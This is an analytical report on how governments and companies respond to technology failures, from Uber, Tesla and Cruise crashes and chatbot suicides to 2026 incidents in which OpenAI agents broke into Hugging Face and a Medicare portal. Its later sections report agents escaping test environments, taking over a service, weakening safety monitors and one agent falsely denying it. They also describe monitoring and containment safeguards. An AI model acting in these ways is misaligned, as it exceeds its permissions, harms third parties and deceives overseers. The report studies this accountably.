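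A bill on self-driving cars was already in trouble in Congress. The House had passed its version in September 2017 without a recorded vote, and a Senate committee had approved a similar one a month later. The House bill would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet existing safety standards, compared with 2,500 under current law. It would also have stopped states from setting their own standards for the cars' design and performance. In return, manufacturers would have had to send federal regulators safety assessments of their cars.

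Five Democratic senators objected to the Senate version of the bill in a letter dated March 14, four days before Herzberg died. The crash then gave them a powerful example. Supporters spent the rest of 2018 trying to attach the bill to other legislation, but it expired when that Congress ended.

It is hard to say whether this made the roads safer. The limit of 2,500 cars stayed in place, which slowed companies down, but the safety assessments stayed voluntary. A high-profile failure can lead legislators to block a law as well as pass one, and the blocked law may contain the only safety duties proposed.

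Enforcement fell on the safety driver rather than Uber. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of supervised probation.

### Tesla and the five-year wait

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in late June 2016, about seven weeks after the fatal crash near Williston. It closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, the agency also said that crashes had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane.

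NHTSA had reassured the public with that figure, but its data could not support it. Quality Control Systems, a consulting firm, sued to get the data and reported in 2019 that the agency had no complete mileage records for most of the cars. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had gone up by 59 percent, though this smaller group may not have been typical either.

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and mileage for cars with systems like Autopilot. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021, without the mileage. It didn't need a new law, because Congress had long ago given it the power to demand information about possible defects. So by late 2017 someone had died, and NHTSA had a specific proposal and the power to carry it out. More Autopilot drivers died in the next four years, and a new administration took office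 in January 2021. The change of officials probably explains the timing better than any one crash, which fits Kingdon's view that policy change takes favorable politics as well as a problem and a proposal.

Another change of administration weakened the order. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes whose only notable result was that the car had to be towed.

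NHTSA had opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall in December 2023 of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla carried out the recall remotely, with a software update that made the warnings to pay attention more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer away from highways, and could lock drivers out of Autosteer if they repeatedly ignored the warnings.

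By April 2024 NHTSA doubted that the update was enough, and it opened a new inquiry into the recall. Crashes had continued in cars that had received the update, and part of the fix was optional or easy for the driver to reverse. Neither the recall nor the reporting order set a general standard for how closely a driver assistance system must check that the driver is watching the road.

Courts had no such standard to apply, so they used ordinary law on negligence and defective products. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A driver using Autopilot had looked down for his dropped phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the road. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million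 in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The main pressure on Tesla's advertising came from California, whose DMV filed a complaint about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in 2022 and found against Tesla in December 2025. The DMV delayed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's license to sell cars to give the company time to comply. Tesla discontinued Autopilot the next month, and the DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026. The DMV got Tesla to comply almost ten years after the Williston crash, by threatening to use the state's long-standing power to license car dealers.

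### Cruise's permits and penalties

California acted much faster against Cruise because the company could not operate without the state's permission. The DMV suspended its permits on October 24, 2023, 22 days after the crash. Less than two months before the crash, another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, had let Cruise charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco (Liedtke, 2023, *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*). City officials had objected that the cars kept malfunctioning.

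The commission accused Cruise of concealing the dragging for 15 days. Liedtke reports that this exposed the company to a fine of $1.5 million, at $100,000 a day, but in June 2024 the commission approved a fine of $112,500. NHTSA then fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors over a false report.

The three fines came to about $2.1 million. In the first nine months of 2024, Cruise cost General Motors about $1.3 billion, or roughly $4.7 million a day, so the fines were less than half a day's losses. Losing the permits did far more damage, so for a company in this position, the chance of being shut down is a much better reason to be honest than the fines are.

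In September 2024, California passed a law that lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. It also requires companies to give emergency crews a way to contact them and to move their cars out of an emergency area when told to. These duties took effect in July 2026, 33 months after the Cruise crash of October 2023. They address complaints that San Francisco's police and firefighters had been making well before the crash, so the crash probably helped the law pass but did not inspire it. The law did little about the misleading account to regulators that had brought Cruise down.

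### Companion chatbots

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI, claiming that his attachment to one of its chatbots had contributed to his suicide that February. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the legislature passed the bill within weeks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

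The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue.

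This is the clearest case of a shock leading to a binding AI rule. The bill came three months after the first lawsuit, addressed the harm alleged in it, and became law in under a year. Even so, the rule was a compromise. The day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might amount to banning minors from using companion chatbots altogether.

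A year later, states were still using older laws. On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

### Washington after the agent incidents

The American government's first large response to the agent incidents was a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's official term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the companies that signed.

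Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the one-page accord, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to have strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

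A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act under consumer protection law against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A company that advertised its outside audits and then skipped them might face the same charge.

The FTC was already looking at the companies' public statements. Its investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that these covered security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26, Curi reports, the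 agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they do not by themselves require a company to change anything.

Earlier in October, a White House task force had announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. It was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The announcement's legal basis is unclear. Seven weeks later, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. The government might be able to withhold contracts from a company that ignored the announcement, but that would not make compliance a legal duty.

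#### Congress and the midterms

In April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety tests of AI models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times report that the bill was still on hold five months later, along with dozens of others. After the breach, Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems but could not get enough support. The chairman of the House committee responsible for AI did not expect a vote until 2027.

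Congress passed no legislation, despite a shock, a bill and some agreement between the parties. Trump had called AI safety risks a "hoax" and argued that regulation would help China. Republicans controlled both houses and had little reason to defy him.

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Trahan plans to propose independent testing of leading models and a law making clear that companies are liable when their AI acts harmfully. Other Democrats want to protect households from electricity costs linked to data centers. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration.

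Trump can veto any of these bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate, which would require support from many Republicans. Democrats could also put AI rules into spending or defense bills that Congress has to pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could persuade enough Republicans to support it.

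The main AI issue in the elections was data centers, not the agent incidents. Pandey reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, both linked to the facilities, lost their seats, but many issues decide elections. The committees that Democrats will now run matter for safety because they can call executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases of their AI acting in unintended ways, but they had no power to require an answer.

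### Australia after the Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it found out in August. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited another month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in September and ordered a rapid review.

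On November 10, about seven weeks later, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It would enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular disclosure of a company's safety framework.

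The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though some commit it to very little. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the review recommended that ministers "consider" mandatory incident reports. Albanese went further and promised them. The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Albanese calling the direct effects of the breach "minor".

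A modest breach therefore led to a bigger promise in seven weeks than the Autopilot deaths did in seven years. So far it is only a promise, and the government has not announced how large the penalties will be.

Before the breach, Australia too was already toughening its language and preparing AI laws to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It had also banned children under 16 from major social media platforms despite American objections, so it was used to confronting technology companies. The breach seems to have changed the content of the plan. A duty to rapidly notify the government addresses OpenAI's slow warning, and the proposed crime addresses the uncertainty over whether the agent's intrusion broke any Australian law.

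### Rules that were there before the shock

Some rules that people might credit to the 2026 incidents predate them. Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face breach. No AI disaster prompted the law, which grew out of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024 and a report by experts he appointed afterward. New York's similar RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed a third, SB 315, in July 2026, too soon after the breach for legislators to have written it in response.

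These laws count against the claim that binding rules come only after something goes wrong. They also show what lawmakers can miss without an accident to learn from. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control over a model, or theft of the model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the catastrophic risk.

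The agent that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of an incident. New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours from January 2027 but define an incident in essentially the same way, so a similar breach next year might not have to be reported in any of the three states.

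The European Union's AI Act has the same difficulty. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. The term covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, and the AI Office found the report inadequate and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the law required a report. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The act also largely exempts testing before release, and OpenAI was running a test when the breach occurred.

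Meanwhile, the EU moved the start of most of its duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, eight months before the breach, because the technical standards were not ready and companies had complained about the burden. The agent incidents did not lead the EU to reverse the delay, and the delayed duties would have had little to do with an escaped agent anyway. Parekh reports that senior European officials spent September discussing tougher rules and worrying about the economic cost if no one else followed.

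### Old powers and new laws

Officials acted fastest when they could use existing powers. Arizona acted in 8 days and California in 22. The FTC sent its subpoenas 90 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The laws that followed the first chatbot lawsuit and the Cruise crash each took about a year to reach the governor, and the robotaxi law took almost two more years to take effect.

Officials don't always use the powers they have, as NHTSA's five-year wait shows. Rules made under such powers are also easy to undo. The agency loosened its reporting order in 2025 without asking Congress, whereas repealing California's chatbot law would take another vote of the legislature.

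Existing legal powers may also be poorly suited to new kinds of harm. The FTC can pursue Anthropic or OpenAI for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but Hugging Face was a company attacked by another company's software, not a misled customer. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A human employee could go to prison for the same attack, but Fischer and Presta point out that prosecutors may have nobody to charge when an AI agent acts by itself.

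Permits explain much of the difference between cars and AI models. California could stop Cruise by withdrawing permission, before anyone had proved a crime or passed a law. An AI developer needs no such permission from the US government to train or test a model, so the government had no permit to suspend after the Hugging Face breach. Australia's plan comes closer to a permit, because the standards would be a condition of doing business there. But a company could leave a market of 28 million people more easily than it could leave the United States, and Australian regulators could not stop a test on American computers from going wrong.

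### Whether rules made after a scandal fit only the last accident

Critics of lawmaking after a scandal argue that officials under pressure write rules to prevent the accident they have just seen. These critics say the next one will probably be different, and that companies will have spent money on compliance that could have gone to reducing more serious risks.

Lieu's kill switch, which seems an obvious thing to demand after an agent escapes, is a good example. It would not have helped when an agent breached the Medicare portal in June, because OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. Monitoring that caught the agent in June would have been much more useful. The reminder every three hours in California's chatbot law may have a similar weakness. It addresses the danger of long sessions and of forgetting that the chatbot is a machine, but a distressed teenager may know that it is a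 machine and confide in it anyway.

In an older example from the car industry, the tire maker Firestone recalled millions of tires in August 2000 after fatal crashes, many of them in Ford Explorers. Congress passed a law within three months. One part led to a requirement closely tied to the scandal, for tire pressure warnings in new cars. Another part required manufacturers to send the safety regulator NHTSA regular data on injuries, warranty claims and complaints, whatever the cause, so the agency could spot other defects early.

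The second provision is the best answer to the critics, because a duty to report is useful even when the next failure is different. NHTSA issued its 2021 order after years of crashes involving driver assistance, largely in response to Autopilot, but the order also covered cars that drive themselves. Two years later Cruise, whose cars had no driver, sent the agency a report that left out the dragging, and the order gave NHTSA grounds to fine the company.

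Writing rules early doesn't solve the problem either, because lawmakers have to guess what an accident will look like and can guess wrong. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The lawmakers who wrote SB 53 thought carefully about catastrophes but left out the kind of breach that happened six months after the law took effect.

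The critics are therefore right about rules that prescribe a particular fix, but much less so about rules that make companies disclose what happened. A disclosure rule still depends on how it defines what must be reported. Australia's plan covers "misaligned behavior", meaning an AI acting against its developer's intentions, even if nobody is hurt. That definition would have included both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. It could also produce more reports than a new regulator can handle, given that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. The European Commission's AI safety unit, by comparison, has about 40 people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government who would test the models and investigate the incidents, and how anyone would know they were able to.

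## Whether companies change their safety practices

A rule that makes a company disclose its failures makes its systems safer only if the company then changes how it works, which it can also do without a rule. Nearly every company promises to improve after a public failure. To judge that promise, we need to know which practices the company adopted, whether outsiders could check them and whether they lasted after the news coverage ended.

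| Case | Main routine | Who outside could check it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Internal review of sensitive AI projects | Nobody | Still in use |
| Tesla Autopilot | Warnings and lockouts for inattentive drivers | Owners and federal investigators | Tesla tightened it, then relaxed parts of it |
| Uber test car | Second person in the car, live monitoring of drivers | Federal investigators | Until Uber gave up the unit in 2020 |
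| Cruise robotaxi | New managers, staged return to the roads, reports to officials | Regulators and prosecutors | About a year |
| Hugging Face breach | Wider monitoring, duty to pause suspicious tests | Reviewers working with OpenAI | Too early to tell |

### What news reports reveal

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest count of responses to AI failures. It covers 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each. An AI model listed the actions that each article reported after the failure and sorted them into 32 types. The model found such actions in 6,893 entries.

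About a third of those entries mentioned an investigation, which was the most common response. Depending on the database, courts, police or regulators acted in 34 to 45 percent of entries, and someone restricted or withdrew the AI system in 20 to 25 percent. Companies denied responsibility or avoided the issue in only 3 to 4 percent.

These figures may overstate how responsive companies are, because the researchers counted announced plans as well as completed actions. The news site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors were found in many of them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Popchanovska and colleagues used a single article per entry, often the first one in the database, so they often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word.

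The figures probably understate how common denial is, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. The count also misses improvements, since engineers may correct a fault without telling anyone. The labels seem reasonably consistent. Two people who labeled 300 entries agreed on about two-thirds of the labels, and the AI model agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other.

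Richards and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting only official statements that the developer or operator had volunteered. Of the 163 reports that the AI Incident Database's editors had tagged as responses to a failure, only five met it. Most of the others recorded what victims, politicians or campaigners had done, or what a company had said when a journalist asked. In the official statements, which included Microsoft's on Tay, companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

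Companies were also less likely to respond when they had both built and run the system, although responsibility was clearest in those cases. Such cases made up 45 percent of all incidents but 33 percent of those with a tagged response. The numbers are small, and editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Richards and colleagues also suspect that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft answered Tay's users with a blog post, but when one of its products harmed an organization, it opened an investigation within a month.

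Outsiders can check some safety changes by using the product. After the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI said it had hired a head of trust and safety and more safety engineers, a claim users had no way to verify. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A parent or journalist can test whether that ban works.

### Microsoft from Tay to Bing

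In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee explained that Microsoft had tried the chatbot on smaller groups and then saw Twitter as "the logical place" to reach a much larger one. Richards and colleagues object that testing a product on more people in stages makes sense but does not justify jumping to a massive audience. Lee also promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Microsoft put Tay back on Twitter by mistake during testing, and it misbehaved again.

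Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Quartz that one of his biggest lessons from Tay was to build AI that could withstand attacks. This was a sensible lesson, because people had deliberately fed Tay offensive material. But it frames the failure as an attack on Microsoft and leaves open whether the company should have released Tay at all.

Microsoft's lasting changes were to its internal organization. The company set up Aether, a committee of engineers, researchers, lawyers and others who advised on AI ethics. In 2017 one of the committee's working groups proposed a special review for certain projects before release. According to *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, a project qualifies if it could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal position or opportunities, or restrict human rights. Horvitz, who co-founded the committee, reports that these reviews led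 Microsoft to refuse or limit some work for customers.

Aether could only advise, so Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI to write and enforce policies. About four years after Tay, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* reported that most of the policies were still in a pilot phase. Microsoft has since required an assessment of every AI project's likely effects, according to its *Responsible AI*.

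It is hard to say how much of this Tay caused. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called it "one of the catalyzing events" in an interview described in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023). IT Pro also considers Tay a wake-up call for a company that had few internal controls on AI. But Horvitz's history of Aether doesn't mention Tay, and other technology companies were writing AI principles in the same years without having had a similar failure. Scott was also speaking in the week Microsoft launched a new chatbot, when it helped the company to present an old embarrassment as useful experience. Tay probably sped up work that Microsoft would have done eventually.

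Scott added that this preparation reduced internal resistance when Microsoft wanted to use OpenAI's technology. A safety routine can therefore make a company more willing to release a product, which is good if the routine works and dangerous if it only reassures people.

#### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched its Bing search chatbot on February 7, 2023. Within days, it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that its name was Sydney. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before release, but Semafor found that early testers had already reported problems. Users in India appear to have seen the same behavior months earlier, according to Fortune (2023).

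Microsoft had withdrawn Tay altogether, but it kept the Bing chatbot running and limited its use, which was a more precise remedy. Long conversations seemed to confuse the system, so the company allowed only five questions per session and 50 per day (Reuters, *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*, 2023). Less than a week later, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was extending the chatbot to its phone apps, which gave it an advantage over Google.

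The tests in India revealed a more serious weakness. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review systems before release. Madhyamam, summarizing a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by journalist Keach Hagey, also says the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there and confirmed it only after the *New Yorker* investigation appeared. Until then, outsiders had to rely on insiders' accounts of the skipped review.

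The joint board was separate from the bodies Microsoft set up after Tay, which did some of the work assigned to them. According to Horvitz, Aether assembled experts to study GPT-4 and advised the product team months before the model became generally available. Microsoft may have followed its own procedures and still failed to predict how the chatbot would behave.

Microsoft also cut some of its safety staff during the release. Its ethics and society team once had 30 members, who helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that a reorganization in October 2022 cut the team to seven people, whom Microsoft laid off in early 2023. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* notes that the company kept its Office of Responsible AI. The company's principles remained in place, but fewer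 people were responsible for helping designers apply them.

Scott and Smith jointly chaired the council that oversaw responsible AI. Microsoft presents this as a sign of commitment from its senior leaders. It also meant that Scott, who set the company's technology strategy, helped supervise the checks on that strategy.

### Keeping drivers attentive at Uber and Tesla

Uber made more specific changes than Microsoft did, because federal investigators had found specific faults. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. It had also programmed its software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the safety driver either. In an emergency, the car depended almost entirely on one person who had been sitting through hours of uneventful driving.

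Uber had weakened that last protection too. About five months before the crash, it reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The self-driving unit had no safety department or formal safety plan. Five days before Elaine Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager, warned executives by email that the test cars were having too many collisions and that drivers needed better supervision.

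After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software. It also put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers live. When testing resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, the cars initially kept to low speeds and a small area. Uber reran the crash in a simulation and calculated that the revised software would have identified Herzberg about 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking half a second later. The calculation was Uber's own, but the company had to describe its changes to investigators who already knew what had gone wrong.

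In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding risks, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. Uber gave up its self-driving unit 13 months later, so we cannot tell whether its new safety practices would have lasted through years without an accident.

Other companies could use what investigators had learned. Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from accounts of the crash, in a study cited by Richards and colleagues. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which carmakers founded in 2019, devoted its first set of recommended practices to choosing, training and supervising test drivers. In 2020 the standards organization UL published UL 4600, which tells developers how to set out the evidence that an automated vehicle is safe. Both documents are voluntary, and there is no public record of how faithfully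 each company follows them. The crash was only one reason for writing them, since the industry needed standards anyway.

A few months after the 2016 Williston crash, Tesla changed Autopilot so that drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could not use it again until they parked. In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention, and to restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for. The other five replied, but Tesla still had not done so by February 2020, when the NTSB's chairman complained publicly.

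Tesla began using a camera inside the car to monitor drivers in 2021, and it strengthened its warnings in the 2023 recall. It later loosened some controls on its more advanced software, Full Self-Driving. In 2024 it stopped requiring drivers to keep touching the wheel if the camera could see them watching the road. In December 2025 Elon Musk said the software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although texting while driving is illegal in most states.

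A camera may be a better test of attention than a hand on the wheel, so the first change was not necessarily a step backward. The second change is much harder to defend. Uber and Tesla also had different incentives. Uber paid its drivers to watch the road, and stricter monitoring made them do it. Tesla had sold its drivers a product that was supposed to make driving easier, and every warning made that product slightly less attractive.

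### Cruise's new managers

In January 2024, Cruise published a report on its dealings with officials, for which lawyers at Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In the days after the crash, Cruise's leaders had focused on correcting the impression that their car, rather than one driven by a person, had hit the pedestrian first. The company kept giving journalists a statement that didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, even after its managers knew.

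The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They did not find that employees had set out to deceive officials. The law firm had a reason to be lenient on that point because it was working for Cruise, but the rest of its report was severe, and Cruise accepted it.

By then Cruise had replaced many of the people responsible. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior managers the next month. It also recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. The new managers brought the cars back in stages during 2024, first with people driving them to collect map data, and then with people supervising the software from the driver's seat.

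Officials could check on Cruise more closely than on any other company discussed here. Its settlement with NHTSA required regular meetings and a plan for correcting its faults, and its November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors required a safety compliance program and annual reports for three years. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis less than four weeks later. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger rides, so its new procedures were never tested in the conditions in which the old ones had failed.

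### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach was not the first sign of trouble at OpenAI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier ones:

- In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that an agent had gone onto the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop.
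- On July 5, after an internal service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19. The earlier events were the kind of near misses that Desai advised companies to study. OpenAI's staff responded to them by repairing a faulty service, but did not recognize that the agents' behavior was the larger problem. The company concedes that some of the signals could have led it to act sooner.

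#### The pause

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Its largest planned training runs remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and product work continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI paused development partly because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the breach, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework already committed it to pause development when a model reached that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent. The pause therefore supports the view that a shock has more effect when someone has decided beforehand how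 to respond.

#### The new safeguards

According to its technical report, OpenAI is requiring code from high-risk tests to run in a separate virtual machine, behind two independent sets of network controls. If one set fails, the other should still contain the agents. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in its defenses, and adding sensors and decoys that should reveal an intruder.

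The most important change may be to monitoring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, called a *chain of thought*. OpenAI already used other models to check this reasoning for signs of deception or rule-breaking, but mainly when its staff were using AI to write code. It is now extending the practice to training and testing, including for models it does not plan to release, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

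The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under a rule like this, anyone who wanted the test to continue on June 27 would have had to justify continuing it. OpenAI is also writing down which behavior requires which response, and who has the authority to stop a test or warn another organization.

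OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for a known incident than for a future one. Forlini also points to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the real reasons for its behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

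Several of the measures were still plans when the report came out. OpenAI was developing a tool to halt tests across the company, and another to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. The report lists some of this unfinished work under "Changes made".

The safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI says they add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. The investigation was a one-time expense, but the company must keep paying for the monitoring, and it will be tempted to cut back if several years pass without another incident.

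#### What outsiders could see

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had promised a technical report, according to Fortune, and it delivered one. The report includes an hour-by-hour timeline, which makes it far more useful to other developers than Microsoft's blog post about Tay.

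OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved. Those two were to publish their own report, which makes this a better check than any Microsoft allowed. But OpenAI invited all three reviewers, and they lacked an NTSB investigator's power to demand evidence that a company wants to withhold.

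OpenAI then disclosed more than the original breach, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. This could become a lasting practice of incident reporting, although OpenAI still decides what to publish and when. The Medicare breach showed the limits of leaving those decisions to the company. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about it, even as it was promising to respond better to incidents.

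On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have pursued their tasks too persistently, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

It is encouraging that OpenAI found these cases and made them public within weeks or months. The cases also show a weakness in its plan, which relies heavily on monitoring. If an agent can switch off a monitor, the network controls have to work without it. OpenAI has designed them to, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they do until something goes wrong.

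### Forgetting and competition

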